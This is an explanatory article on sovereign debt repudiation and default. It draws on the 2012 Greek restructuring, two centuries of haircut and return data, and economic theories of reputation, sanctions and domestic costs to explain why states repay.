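# Debt repudiation and cancelled claims on powerful states

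## What a claim on a state is and how a state can break it

A state repudiates a debt when it declares that it does not owe the debt and will not pay it. This is the most direct way to escape an obligation, but it is rare. Governments more often pay late, press their lenders to accept less, change a law on which the claim depends, or repay in money that has lost much of its value. Lenders have little recourse, because the remedies a court offers against a company mostly fail against a country, but they still lend to governments on an enormous scale.

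### Government bonds and their holders

Most lending to states takes the form of government bonds. The buyer hands over a sum of money, the principal, and the government promises to pay interest on fixed dates and return the principal when the bond matures. Until then the holder can sell the bond to anyone, at a price that falls when buyers start to doubt the government. The *Global Debt Report 2026* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, puts its members' outstanding government bonds at a record 61 trillion dollars. Governments pay off little of this out of taxes. Nearly 80 per cent of what they borrowed in 2025 replaced older debt that was falling due, so even a state that wants no extra money needs willing lenders every year.

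Foreigners are the largest group of government bondholders across the United States, the euro area and Japan. They own 28 per cent of the bonds, and the countries' own central banks own another 20 per cent, according to the OECD's *The investor base for government and corporate bond markets* (2026). The mix varies widely by country. The OECD found that foreigners hold 34 per cent of the combined government and company bond market in the United States, while the central bank holds 39 per cent of Japan's. Banks, insurers, investment funds, pension funds and households own most of the rest. Pension funds and life insurers like long bonds because they owe payments decades ahead, so many people who have never bought a bond depend on bonds for their pensions or life insurance.

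The effects of a default depend on who holds the debt. A government that defaults on its own residents mostly shifts the loss within the country, and may wreck domestic banks. Defaulting on foreigners pushes part of the loss abroad but can cut local firms off from foreign credit. In *Sovereign Default*, a survey of the field for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Ams, Baqir and colleagues add that governments now find it very hard to separate the two groups, because foreigners buy bonds on the domestic market and residents buy bonds abroad.

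### Why a state is not an ordinary debtor

When a company cannot pay its debts, a bankruptcy court can halt the creditors' lawsuits, work out what the company owns, and either divide it among the creditors or impose a plan that keeps the company in business. States have no such court. According to the legal essay *Levers of Default* (2026), they rely instead on custom, non-binding informal rules, and whatever procedures the parties wrote into the bond.

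A creditor that sues on its own runs into sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue a state or seize its property without the state's consent or a legal exception. The United States and other countries have enacted exceptions, chiefly for commercial dealings, so a lender can often win a judgment, but collecting on it is harder. Most of a state's property lies inside its own borders, where, according to Brookings' *Revisiting Sovereign Bankruptcy* (2016), judges are reluctant to side with creditors against their own government. Much of its property abroad consists of embassies, central bank funds and military installations, which have special protection. Creditors can more easily seize property that a state uses for trade.

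Unlike a company, a debtor state that regrets a contract can also change contract law, at least at home. Gelpern and Panizza (2022), in *Enough Potential Repudiation*, argue that scholars have focused on immunity and should give more attention to this power over domestic law. The only legal check on it is the constitution, as the state's own courts interpret and enforce it.

### Governing law, and Greece in 2012

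How far that authority reaches depends on a bond's governing law, the legal system under which the government issued it. A legislature can later change the terms of bonds issued under its own country's law, but if the bonds are under foreign law, usually that of New York or England, the government has to negotiate any changes with bondholders.

In the spring of 2012, Greece asked private investors to swap about €206 billion of bonds for new ones worth much less. *The Greek Debt Restructuring* (Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati, 2013) reconstructs the operation in detail. Some 86 per cent of the debt was under Greek law, in bonds that had no procedure for a majority vote, so changing the terms required the consent of every holder. On 23 February the Greek parliament passed a statute that replaced unanimity with a vote. The result would bind all holders if investors with at least half of the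 face value took part and two-thirds of the votes by value were in favour. The statute treated all the Greek-law bonds as a single pool, which made it nearly impossible for any investor to buy a large enough stake to block the deal. Holders of 82.5 per cent accepted, and the rest had to take the new bonds as well.

Parliament could not do this to the bonds under foreign law, mostly English law. Those bonds had their own voting clauses, and their holders voted one bond at a time. The holders of sixteen bonds rejected Greece's offer. Investors with €6.4 billion of bonds, nearly all under foreign law, stayed out of the exchange, and as of July 2013 Greece had repaid in full those that had come due. One investor could therefore get back less than half their money while another, with much the same promise from Greece, got back all of it. Greece's new bonds were under English law, which was part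 of their appeal.

Most of the world's government debt is still under the law of the state that owes it, as Ams and colleagues note. The United States borrows only in dollars and only under American law. Its bonds have no full contract, so a reader has to piece together the terms from statutes and Treasury regulations. Investors accept this because they have long regarded an American default as unthinkable. The United States, the strongest borrower, therefore owes the kind of debt that a debtor can most easily rewrite, and its creditors rely on its reasons for not doing so.

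### The ways a claim can fail

A state defaults when it fails to pay a debt as promised, either by missing payments or by changing the terms to the creditor's loss. A definition that covered only breaches of contract would leave out Greece's 2012 exchange, which gave bondholders one of their largest losses ever, although Greece missed no payment and broke no contract.

A missed payment is the simplest case. Bonds usually allow a grace period of 10 to 30 days for late interest, and some lapses are trivial. In July 1998 Venezuela paid interest on a bond a week late and explained that the official who signed the cheques had been unavailable. A moratorium is a public decision to stop paying, made by announcement or by law. The government need not deny that it owes the money, and often intends the stop to be temporary, as Mexico did in 1982 while it prepared to renegotiate. But a moratorium can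 also last indefinitely. Britain suspended payment on its First World War debt to the United States in 1934 and has never resumed.

Most defaults end in a restructuring, such as the Greek one, in which creditors exchange old debt for new debt on worse terms. The haircut is the share of the claim's value that the creditor loses. If the old promises were worth 100 and the new ones are worth 60, the haircut is 40 per cent. A creditor can take a haircut even when the new bond has the same face value as the old one, because money that arrives ten years late is worth less. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), which compiles two centuries of restructurings with foreign private lenders, finds that about half of them only postponed repayment and left the face value unchanged.

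Repudiation differs from all of these because the state denies that it owes the debt. It usually follows a change of regime. The Bolsheviks renounced the tsars' debts after the revolution of 1917, and the communist governments of China and Cuba later renounced their predecessors' debts. Other governments avoid the word even when they have no plan to pay, because repudiation has all the consequences of a missed payment and leaves less to negotiate.

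Abrogation is narrower, because the state cancels one term of a contract by law and leaves the rest in force. In 1933 the US Congress cancelled the clauses in government bonds that entitled holders to payment in gold or its equivalent. The government kept paying interest and principal, but in dollars that were soon worth less gold. Whether this was a default is still disputed.

A state that owes its own currency can reduce the value of a claim through inflation, without changing the contract. It creates more of the currency, and the holder receives every unit due but can buy less with it. After the German hyperinflation of 1923, the government's wartime bonds were worth almost nothing. Rating agencies, which grade borrowers' reliability, do not normally count inflation as default, although they do count a forced conversion of the debt into another currency. The holder's loss may be the same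 either way. More governments can now inflate away their debts, because they increasingly borrow in their own currencies, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in 2025. Greece could not do so because, as Xafa (2013) observed, it was bankrupt in its own currency, the euro, and had no power to inflate it. A state can also use taxes to reduce what holders receive. In 1999 Turkey imposed a retroactive tax of 4 to 19 per cent on the interest from bonds that investors already held.

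Finally, a legislature can repeal or amend the law that grants a benefit. In 1954 the US Congress ended old-age pensions for people deported on certain grounds, including some who had paid into the system for years.

### Ability and willingness to pay

A state's ability to pay is distinct from its willingness to pay. A company's ability to pay can be estimated by adding up what it owns and earns. A state has no such limit, because it can nearly always tax more or spend less. Almost any default therefore involves some choice about whether the loss should fall on creditors or on taxpayers and the people who rely on public spending.

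Greece shows that the figures do little to settle whether a state can pay its debts. It cut its deficit by about 5 per cent of national income in 2010, but the effort stalled in the first half of 2011. The economy was shrinking, opposition was growing and debt was above 140 per cent of national income, and the IMF's staff would no longer vouch that Greece could carry the debt. Further cuts might have made payment arithmetically possible, but each cut also threatened to shrink the economy that had to supply the taxes. At some point, saying that Greece could not pay came to mean that no government could impose the cuts and stay in office.

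The size of a debt does not show whether a state is unable or unwilling to pay either. Ams and colleagues cite research by Carmen Reinhart and others which found that some countries have defaulted with debts of only 20 per cent of national income, while others have carried more than 100 per cent for decades without trouble. A state's claim that it cannot pay is most convincing when it owes foreign currency, which it cannot print. One study that Ams and colleagues review found that the risk of default is especially high once short-term debt exceeds 130 per cent of a country's foreign currency reserves. A government's conduct is often better evidence of unwillingness than any ratio. A government is choosing not to pay if it stops paying one group of creditors while paying another on time, or if it does not resume payments when its revenues recover.

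### Contracts, property, profits and benefits

A bond is a contract claim. The holder is entitled to a payment because the state promised it, and can ask a court for damages if the state breaks that promise. Many other people expect money from a state on a different basis, which affects what they can do if the state stops paying.

Someone with a property right owns a thing, such as a house. The state can take it, but many constitutions require compensation when it does. A share of profits is a weaker claim, since a shareholder in a state-owned company has a right only to a portion of whatever the company distributes. The company can distribute nothing in a bad year, or when its managers decide to keep the money, without breaking a promise. A statutory benefit is a payment required by statute, such as a state pension. The recipient has no contract, and the legislature can usually amend the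 statute.

Some claims fit more than one category. The Greek exchange included a security that paid extra only if the economy grew faster than a target path, so it was a contract that also gave holders a share in the country's fortunes. Contract claims can also count as property. According to Zettelmeyer and colleagues, Greece could in theory have legislated new payment terms outright, but it held a vote partly because investors might have challenged such a law as an expropriation under the Greek constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. Some small bondholders brought a complaint under the convention anyway. In 2016, in *Mamatas and Others v. Greece*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that their bonds were possessions but found no violation.

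### Four questions to ask of any case

Cases as different as a revolution and a pension reform can be compared by asking the same four questions about each: whether the state could pay, what its creditors could do, what the state lost by refusing, and what the creditors finally got.

For Greece, the answer to the first question is doubtful, for the reasons above. A committee negotiated for the large banks and insurers, but their regulators and governments wanted a deal and could pressure them. Holders of Greek-law bonds could be outvoted, and only holders of foreign-law bonds had real power to refuse.

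The restructuring's cost to Greece is hard to isolate. Greece's new bonds began trading at an average yield of 15.3 per cent, higher than that of any other government in the euro area. But Greece had already lost access to the bond markets in April 2010, two years before the exchange, so the restructuring can hardly be the only cause of the high yield. The state also had to put money into Greek banks to cover their losses on its bonds. Even after subtracting that money, Zettelmeyer and colleagues estimate that Greece gained about €100 billion, or half of its national income in 2012.

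For every €100 of old bonds, creditors received €15 in short-term notes from the European rescue fund and €31.50 in new Greek bonds with low interest and late maturities, plus the growth-linked security. The press reported a loss of 75 per cent. Zettelmeyer and colleagues put the average loss at 59 to 65 per cent, depending on the method, and found that people whose bonds had less than a year to run lost the most.

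## How often states default and how much creditors lose

Greece's private creditors lost more than most. Graf von Luckner and colleagues studied 327 restructurings between governments and foreign lenders since 1815 and found an average loss of about 45 per cent. They put the loss at 100 per cent in only ten cases, or about 3 per cent. Their study is the best available guide to what happens after an ordinary default, but it is less useful for powerful states, which seldom owe the kind of debt it covers.

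### How the study counts defaults

The 327 restructurings belong to 205 default spells, each of which starts with a default and ends with a restructuring that holds for at least two years. For *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo*, Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch (2019) compiled the terms of restructurings before 1970 from the reports of bondholders' associations, stock exchange yearbooks and investors' manuals. For later decades they used existing databases and worked out twelve recent cases themselves.

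The average loss covers only central governments' debts to foreign banks and bondholders. It excludes short-term credit, debts to a state's own residents, loans from other governments, and the debts of provinces and cities. It also counts only deals that the two sides carried out, so most unsettled defaults are missing. The Bank of Canada (2025), which keeps a database of defaults with the Bank of England, found that in 2024 Venezuela was in default on $53 billion of foreign-currency bonds and Lebanon on $43 billion. Neither default will affect the average until it is settled. Since long defaults tend to end in large losses, the average is probably a little too low.

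Creditors lost less than 17 per cent in a quarter of the spells and more than 79 per cent in another quarter. In about a dozen restructurings the haircut was negative, meaning that the creditors gained. Most of these deals came early in a crisis, when a government offered higher interest in exchange for more time.

### Calculating a haircut

To compare an old bond with its replacement, economists convert both into present values. The present value of a future payment is the sum that would grow into that payment if someone invested it today at a given interest rate. The haircut is then:

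Haircut = 1 − (present value of the new debt ÷ present value of the old debt)

Suppose an investor holds a bond that will pay 106 in one year, 100 in principal and 6 in interest. The government replaces it with a bond that pays 4 a year for ten years and then returns the 100. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the old payment is worth 96.4 today and the new ones are worth 63.1. The haircut is 1 − 63.1/96.4, or 34.5 per cent, although the government still owes the full principal of 100.

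The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 5 per cent, the same exchange produces a haircut of 8.6 per cent. Graf von Luckner and colleagues use the yield at which the new bonds trade just after the exchange, because it reflects what investors then think of the government's promises. They apply the same yield to the old bond, so the haircut measures how much worse off a participant is than a holdout, a creditor who refuses the exchange, if the government later pays the holdout in full.

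One restructuring often fails to end a default. More than a third of the spells needed two or more, and some needed seven. To add up the losses, the study introduces the "Bulow-Rogoff haircut", named after the economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff, who in 1989 described sovereign debt as a contract under constant renegotiation. Each restructuring leaves creditors with some fraction of their wealth:

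Fraction kept = 1 − (share of the debt restructured × haircut)

Multiplying these fractions together gives the share creditors keep over the whole spell, and the rest is the cumulative haircut. Suppose a government first restructures half its debt to foreign private lenders at a 20 per cent haircut, so these lenders as a group keep 0.9 of their wealth. It later restructures 80 per cent of the debt at a 50 per cent haircut, and they keep 0.6 of what remained. They end up with 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, of their original wealth, and have lost 46 per cent. A simple average of the two haircuts would give 35 per cent.

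Brazil made six deals with its creditors between 1983 and 1994, with haircuts ranging from −9 to 29 per cent, but the cumulative haircut was 46.6 per cent. Poland made four deals during its default spell of 1981 to 1994, with haircuts of 12 to 59 per cent, and its creditors lost 93 per cent in total.

Measured deal by deal, haircuts on bank loans between 1970 and 1997 averaged 34 per cent, compared with 51 per cent on bonds before 1970. When losses are added up over each default spell, the averages are 47 per cent for the bank loans and 46 per cent for the bonds. The banks therefore lost about as much as earlier bondholders, but over several restructurings. For the whole sample, the median haircut is 38 per cent per restructuring and 42 per cent per spell, while the mean is 42 per cent per restructuring and 46 per cent per spell.

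### When creditors lose most

Creditors lose most when a default coincides with war, revolution or the break-up of a state. Haircuts averaged about 60 per cent in default spells that overlapped with one of these upheavals and about 40 per cent in the others. Since 1987, the median haircut for low-income countries has been twice that for upper-middle-income countries. States that defaulted on their first foreign borrowing had a median haircut of 54 per cent, against 36 per cent for more experienced borrowers. Losses were also larger when the state had more foreign debt before the default or its economy shrank more afterwards.

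Many of these conditions occur together, since a poor country in revolution is also likely to have a collapsing economy and a long default. Graf von Luckner and colleagues therefore put them all into one regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Debt, income, revolution and the length of the default remained significant, though revolution only weakly. First-time borrowing no longer made a clear difference. A default that lasted five years longer was associated with a haircut 12.5 percentage points higher.

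This does not prove that delay causes losses. A long default can ruin an economy and leave less for creditors, but creditors may also hold out longer when the government's offer is very low. Meyer (2024), in *200 years of sovereign debt crises*, also warns against causal conclusions because defaults have many causes at once. The regression also contains no measure of a state's power over its creditors, and the income and debt figures that help show whether a state could pay are very little help in judging whether anyone could force it to.

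### Why foreign bonds still paid well

Lending to foreign governments has been a good business, even though creditors lose nearly half their money in a typical default. Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch collected 266,000 monthly prices of 1,552 bonds, issued by 91 countries in pounds or dollars and traded in London or New York between 1815 and 2016. They calculated that an investor who held all of them in proportion to their size would have earned an average of 6.85 per cent a year after inflation, missed payments and haircuts. That was about 4 percentage points more than British or American government bonds paid.

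Both findings can be true because a haircut is the loss on bonds in one restructuring, while the return covers all bonds in all years. Most bonds are not being restructured in any given year. Averaged over every year from 1815 to 1973, haircuts cost investors 1.2 per cent a year, and the portfolio still returned 6.5 per cent.

High interest offset the losses, with interest payments supplying about 70 per cent of the return before inflation. If a country defaults once every twenty years and costs its creditors 45 per cent each time, the loss averages 2.25 per cent a year, so lenders who charge 4 percentage points more than the safe rate still earn more than that rate. Some governments in default also keep paying part of the interest, and bond prices often recover. Investors who bought two years before a default broke even, on average, about four years after it. In the worst quarter of cases,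 they had still not broken even after six years.

The 7 per cent figure has two limitations. It leaves out 1974 to 1994, when governments borrowed mainly from banks and there were too few bonds to form a representative portfolio. The available evidence suggests that returns in the 1980s were well below average. The figure is also a simple average of yearly returns, which makes volatile investments look better than they are. An investor who loses 50 per cent one year and gains 50 per cent the next has an average return of zero but is left with only three-quarters of the original money. Compounded, the return on the whole portfolio was 5.8 per cent a year.

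The gap between simple and compounded returns can be much wider for a single country. Russian bonds returned 5.6 per cent a year as a simple average but only 0.6 per cent compounded. The equivalent figures for Chinese bonds were 2.1 per cent and −1.1 per cent. An investor with bonds from fifty countries could absorb the losses from the Russian and Chinese revolutions, but the high average return was no help to someone who had lent only to Russia. An earlier study of ten countries, by Peter Lindert and Peter Morton, found that foreign bonds earned only 0.4 percentage points more than safe ones. Meyer and colleagues attribute this partly to the weight of Russia and Turkey in such a small group.

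### How often states default

The 205 spells amount to about one new default a year worldwide. The pace has risen as the number of states has grown. Of the 205 spells, 99 fall after 1970, or nearly two a year. There were some 150 to 190 independent states over most of that period, so the chance that a given state would default on foreign private lenders in any one year was roughly 1 per cent.

States spend far more time in default than this suggests, because defaults last for years. The average default lasted well over 20 years before 1870 and has lasted about 8 since 1970. In the sample that Meyer and colleagues use, the median country has been in default for 20 per cent of the years since 1815 or its independence. Defaults also come in waves. More than 40 per cent of the foreign bonds in their data, by value, were in default in the 1830s, in the 1870s and after the Great Depression, but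 almost none were between 2006 and 2016.

The Bank of Canada uses a broader definition, which includes late payments to other governments, international lenders and suppliers. It found 86 governments in default in 2024, down from 92 the year before. The amounts were mostly small and together came to $425 billion, or 0.4 per cent of the world's public debt. Venezuela, Russia, Iraq and Lebanon accounted for 55 per cent of the total. Advanced economies had no debt in default.

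Past defaults give some warning of future ones. Reinhart and Rogoff, who examined more than sixty countries, regard two decades without a relapse as an important marker that a state has left its crises behind. But states with clean records can also default. Lebanon later did, though Meyer and colleagues counted it among the 21 countries that had never defaulted on foreign private lenders as of 2016.

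### The debts that powerful states owe

The zero for advanced economies partly reflects what these databases count. Many rich countries once borrowed in London or New York in a foreign currency, but as they grew richer they switched to borrowing at home and dropped out of the market that the 200-year record covers. The United States and Britain appear in the study of returns mainly as the "risk-free" benchmark for other countries.

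The haircut study's sample excludes the three main ways in which rich states have let down their creditors. It could not count the American abrogation of gold clauses in 1933, which affected dollar bonds under American law, or Britain's suspension in 1934 of its war debt, owed to another government. It also omits losses from inflation.

Rich states may still default less often than poor ones, because they have better reasons to keep their promises and more means to do so. But nobody has built an equally complete record of their domestic defaults, and Graf von Luckner and colleagues acknowledge that domestic defaults are much less well documented than foreign ones. Holders of American or British debt cannot use the low official rate to judge how likely the government is to change a law or let prices rise. At most, the rate shows that a rich state rarely stops paying foreigners in a currency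 it does not control.

### Repudiation and political upheaval

The 3 per cent figure for repudiation needs even more care. It is a share of restructurings, not the chance that a state will repudiate its debt in a given year. As a share of default spells, the same ten cases come to about 5 per cent. Graf von Luckner and colleagues describe the circumstances of each:

| Debtor | Start of default | What happened |
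|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1823 | A restored absolute monarchy rejected the debts of the liberal government |
| Portugal | 1834 | The victors in a war over the throne voided the debts of Dom Miguel |
| Mexico | 1865 | The republic voided the debts of Maximilian, an emperor installed by France |
| Dominican Republic | 1872 | Parliament rejected a settlement and declared the debts illegitimate |
| Ottoman Empire | 1915 | The empire broke up |
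| Russia | 1917 | The Bolsheviks cancelled the tsars' debts |
| China | 1938 | The communists repudiated debts already in default after they took power in 1949 |
| Latvia | 1940 | The Soviet Union annexed the country |
| Lithuania | 1940 | The Soviet Union annexed the country |
| Cuba | 1960 | Castro's government repudiated all foreign debts |

In nine of the ten cases the old regime or the state itself had fallen, and the new rulers were usually refusing to repay money that their enemies had borrowed. Only the Dominican parliament repudiated debts without such a break. Even a formal repudiation can end in a settlement. Meyer and colleagues record that the Dominican Republic settled after 16 years at a haircut of 95 per cent. Spain settled after ten years, and they calculate that its creditors lost only 40 per cent.

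The cases are also too closely connected to support a precise rate. Even if they were ten independent events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 5 per cent. They are not independent, because communist governments were responsible for half of them, and the Soviet Union alone for three. If the Bolsheviks had lost the Russian civil war, the count might be seven or fewer. The count also does not reflect the amounts involved, since Russia accounts for nearly two-thirds of the repudiated debt for which the study gives an amount.

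The 3 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for a government that expects to stay in power, because such a government has easier ways to escape a debt than declaring that it owes nothing. The figure is probably far too low for a regime that has just overthrown the borrower, though the study does not report how many such regimes accepted the old debts. A creditor of a powerful state first has to judge how likely the government is to fall to people who reject its debts, and an average over two centuries of mostly weaker borrowers is little help with that.

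## Why states repay: reputation, sanctions and domestic politics

Economists have proposed three main reasons why a government in no danger of falling would still pay its debts: it wants to borrow again, its creditors can punish it, or default would hurt its own residents. For most of the countries in the default statistics, all three favour payment. A poor country usually wants more loans, depends on trade with its creditors and has local banks that hold large amounts of government bonds. Which explanation is right matters much more when the debtor is rich, powerful and able to finance itself.

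### Paying in order to borrow again

According to the reputation theory, states repay because they want to be able to borrow again. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) describes the standard model, in which a country's income alternates between good and bad years. The country borrows in bad years so that its people don't have to cut their spending too sharply, and repays in good ones. Lenders have no court or army to enforce repayment, so they can punish a defaulter only by refusing to lend to it again.

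The temptation to default comes in a good year, when a repayment is due. In simplified form, the country pays if:

β × (C − A) ≥ u(y) − u(y − R)

The right side is the gain from keeping the money, where y is this year's income, R is the repayment, and u measures how well off the country is at a given level of spending. Extra spending raises u by less and less, so an extra 10 matters much more in a famine than in a boom. The left side is the value of being able to borrow in future. C is the country's total well-being from next year onwards if it can still borrow, and A is the same total if it cannot. β, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government gives to next year compared with this one.

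Suppose income alternates between 120 and 80, the interest rate is 5 per cent, β is 0.9, and u is the natural logarithm, a common choice. If the country borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 21 in each good one, it can spend 100 in bad years and 99 in good ones, instead of 80 and 120. Keeping the 21 would raise its well-being by 0.19 this year, but losing access to credit would lower its discounted future well-being by 0.24, so the government repays. If it borrowed the same amount in every bad year, lenders could safely lend it up to about 24 each time. But if income swung only between 105 and 95, the country would default on a loan of any size, because evening out such small swings is worth too little.

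Suppose the original country discovers oil while it owes the 21, and can count on an income of 120 every year from then on. It no longer needs to borrow for bad years, so C equals A and the left side of the inequality is zero. Keeping the 21 is still worth 0.19, so the country defaults. It would default even if it owed only 1.

*The Pure Theory of Country Risk* (Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz, 1986) shows that lenders will refuse to lend at all if they know when a country will stop borrowing. If a country will take no loans after year ten, it has no reason to repay in year ten, so nobody will make a loan that falls due then. That removes its reason to repay in year nine, and so on back to the present. The same logic applies to a poor country that borrows to build railways and factories. It may need the money badly today, but once it has enough capital, it will have only repayments left to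 make. In this theory, a debtor is reliable because it expects to need credit later.

Eaton and colleagues also give a rule for any kind of penalty. Lenders can safely advance an amount L only if L < P/(1 + i), where P is the penalty's cost to the borrower and i is the interest rate. At 5 per cent, a penalty worth 105 supports a loan of just under 100. If everyone knows the size of the penalty, a weak penalty leads to small loans but never to default. Defaults occur when income is uncertain, mostly when it turns out to be low. Eaton and Gersovitz point out that charging a defaulter a higher interest rate on its next loan is not a penalty, because the defaulter need not pay that either.

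Defaults are only loosely linked to low output. *Sovereign Debt* (Aguiar and Amador, 2013), a review of the theory, cites work by Michael Tomz and Mark Wright on 169 defaults. On average, output was 1.6 percentage points below trend when a default began, but more than a third of the defaults began when output was at or above trend.

### Why a defaulter might simply save

Losing access to loans hurts a country only if it has no good substitute for them. Eaton and Gersovitz recognised that a government could build up reserves, or build irrigation dams to guard against crop failure. They thought these measures would seldom be enough, partly because creditors might confiscate a defaulter's savings abroad, leaving it only gold, which earns no interest.

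That answer relies on more than reputation, since creditors need a court to confiscate anything. In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1988; final version 1989) asked what happens when creditors cannot confiscate anything. Suppose the country with incomes of 120 and 80 refuses to repay the 21 in a good year and puts 20 in a foreign bank at 5 per cent, which leaves it 100 to spend. In the bad year it withdraws 21 and spends 101, and it repeats this in every later cycle. Had it kept borrowing and repaying, it would have spent 99 in good years and 100 in bad ones, so defaulting leaves it better off by 1 every year from then on.

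The general proof assumes that the country is too small to affect world interest rates and that many lenders compete for its business. Creditors can refuse it new loans but cannot interfere with its trade or seize its property. The country can still buy "cash-in-advance" contracts, under which it pays a foreign firm now for a payout later and never owes anything more. The payout can depend on the same events as the loan repayments did, such as a fall in export prices, and the firm pays because courts in the firm's own country would force it to. The proof also assumes that the country's future income has a finite value, so the country cannot repay old loans with new ones forever.

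Under these premises, the debt can never be worth more than some fraction of the country's future income. When the debt reaches its highest-ever fraction of that income, the country can stop paying its lenders and buy cash-in-advance contracts that protect it as well as the loans did and always cost less than the repayments. The country therefore gains by defaulting, and lenders who foresee this will lend nothing. Bulow and Rogoff add a second theorem for creditors who can harm the country directly. These creditors can lend up to the present value of that harm, and a good repayment record does not raise the limit.

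They also tried to answer the obvious objections to their result. A country might not find insurance against the exact shocks it faces, but export prices, foreign demand and even weather are closely related to things that investors already trade. Changing banks might be expensive, but less so than repaying a large foreign debt. They were less sure about a government that knows more about its economy than investors do, because a default might make investors expect the worst and charge it more for insurance. They left that case to further research.

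Bulow and Rogoff doubted that reputation alone explains repayment, because contracts for loans to poor countries usually gave authority to courts in the lenders' countries. If only reputation mattered, lenders should not care which country's courts had authority. But legal sanctions poorly explain why foreigners also hold a great deal of American government debt under American law, and the theorem covers only small countries.

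### Bargaining under threat

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, work out how much creditors can extract through sanctions, starting from the harm they can do to a country's trade. A state that repudiates its debts has to ship goods by roundabout routes so that creditors cannot seize them, and it loses the short-term bank credit on which most trade depends. Peruvian officials estimated that avoiding sanctions after a total default would cost their country 10 to 15 per cent of the value of its trade.

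Creditors would rather have money than seized cargo, and the state would rather trade freely, so both sides gain from a deal. In the model they take turns proposing how to divide the proceeds of the country's exports. Goods spoil while they argue. The state can also walk away, and either consume the goods at home or ship them without permission and lose part of the proceeds. The creditors' share of export revenue is the smallest of three numbers:

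- (g + d)/(2g + d + r), where g is the yearly rate at which goods spoil, d is the rate at which the government discounts the future, and r is the world interest rate
- (p − 1)/p, where p is the value of the goods abroad divided by their value at home
- s, the share of revenue that the state would lose by trading without a deal

Suppose exports are worth 100 a year, g is 20 per cent, d is 10 per cent, r is 5 per cent, p is 1.25 and s is 12 per cent. The three numbers are then 55, 20 and 12 per cent, so creditors get 12 a year. At 5 per cent interest, those payments are worth 240. The debt is worth that much even if the country promised to repay 1,000, so creditors who forgave a tenth of the promised amount would give up almost nothing.

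When the first number in the formula is the smallest, a rise in world interest rates can help a debtor that already owes more than it will ever pay, because its bankers become impatient to invest their money elsewhere and settle for less. Bulow and Rogoff suggest this is one reason so many countries stopped paying in full when rates rose in the early 1980s. They also warn that if other countries value trade with the debtor highly enough, the debtor and its banks can hold out until foreign taxpayers contribute to the settlement.

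Creditors have occasionally acted on the threat of sanctions. After Chile nationalised the copper mines of the American company Kennecott in 1971, Kennecott pursued the state through foreign courts. It won more than the mines' pre-1965 book value, although it had already sold a majority stake. In earlier periods, creditors' governments sometimes sent warships. In the 2010s, court rulings against Argentina gave bondholders a new way to press states for payment.

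Graf von Luckner and colleagues think the partial losses and repeated deals in their data support the bargaining model. In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, a default wipes out the whole debt. But partial losses are also compatible with reputation. In a theory by Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck, which Aguiar and Amador review, lenders excuse part of the payment and keep lending if they can see that the country has had bad luck. The country loses its good reputation only if it defaults without such an excuse.

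### How reputation might work after all

The argument against reputation fails if a defaulter has nowhere safe to save. Aguiar and Amador describe several reasons why a defaulter might be unable to save. Kenneth Kletzer and Brian Wright consider a world in which no court can hold banks to their promises either. A bank could then keep a defaulter's deposit, so the country would need to stay on good terms with banks to save as well as to borrow. In Mark Wright's version, a few banks do keep their promises but will not sell insurance to a defaulter, because that would undermine their own lending. Manuel Amador attributes the obstacle to the country's politics. Where rival groups share power, each wants to spend the state's savings before the others can, so the fund meant to replace foreign loans never builds up.

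Reputation may also matter outside the debt market. In *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, Kehoe and Cole (1997) accept that a country able to save gets only temporary benefits from a good relationship with its bankers. But they argue that a default can also damage the country's many other relationships that depend on trust.

Before Brazil's 2002 election, investors feared that the left-wing candidate, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, would not respect property rights. Between January and the October vote, the stock market lost a third of its value, and the extra interest on Brazil's bonds rose above 20 percentage points. Lula won, cut the budget and kept paying. Sandleris (2016), in *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, sees the repayment as a signal to investors in the wider economy. Any government can promise to be friendly to business, but repaying a large debt is expensive and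 worthwhile only for a government that expects to gain a lot from new investment.

Bulow and Rogoff had already considered effects of this kind, and argued that a wider loss of trust is another penalty for default, which limits the debt as a trade sanction would. On this view, the two sides disagree partly over what to call reputation. The practical question for a creditor is how much the state values its other relationships.

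Other theories concern what investors learn from a government's behaviour. In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Michael Tomz draws on three centuries of debt to argue that investors judge a government by its record and revise their opinion when it acts unexpectedly. If they think a government pays only when times are good, they learn little from a default in a depression. Paying through the depression would improve its standing, while defaulting in a boom would ruin it. First-time borrowers have no record for investors to judge.

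*Reputation and Sovereign Default* models a similar idea formally. It assumes that a government is either committed or opportunistic and can switch between the two without lenders seeing it. A committed government cannot default, while an opportunistic one defaults whenever that suits it. The opportunistic government borrows exactly as a committed one would, so lenders discover its type only when it defaults. Some evidence suggests that investors do try to infer a government's type. Fourakis (2022) compared the price of insurance against default with IMF forecasts. When a government ran a larger deficit than the IMF had forecast, investors' estimate of the default risk rose by more than the extra debt alone could explain.

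Investors' ability to learn about a government's preferences from its payment record does not fully answer Bulow and Rogoff. Their proof holds even when investors are unsure of those preferences, as long as they believe the country would rather have more than less. Some governments may pay out of principle even when they would gain by defaulting, and their creditors are safe. But investors cannot tell from a long record of payment whether a government is one of these or has never had a good enough reason to default.

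### Default at home

The creditors discussed so far have all been foreigners. Defaulting on residents saves the country nothing, because it only shifts the loss from some residents to others.

Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi argue that the main cost of default must be domestic, because creditors rarely impose sanctions and defaulters can soon borrow again. In their model, default harms the economy by weakening domestic banks. Suppose a state owes 60 to foreigners and 40 to its own banks. If it defaults on everything, it keeps 60 in the country, but the banks have 40 less to lend and some firms can no longer invest. If each unit the banks lose costs the economy 2 units of income, the default costs 80, more than the 60 kept, and the government is better off paying.

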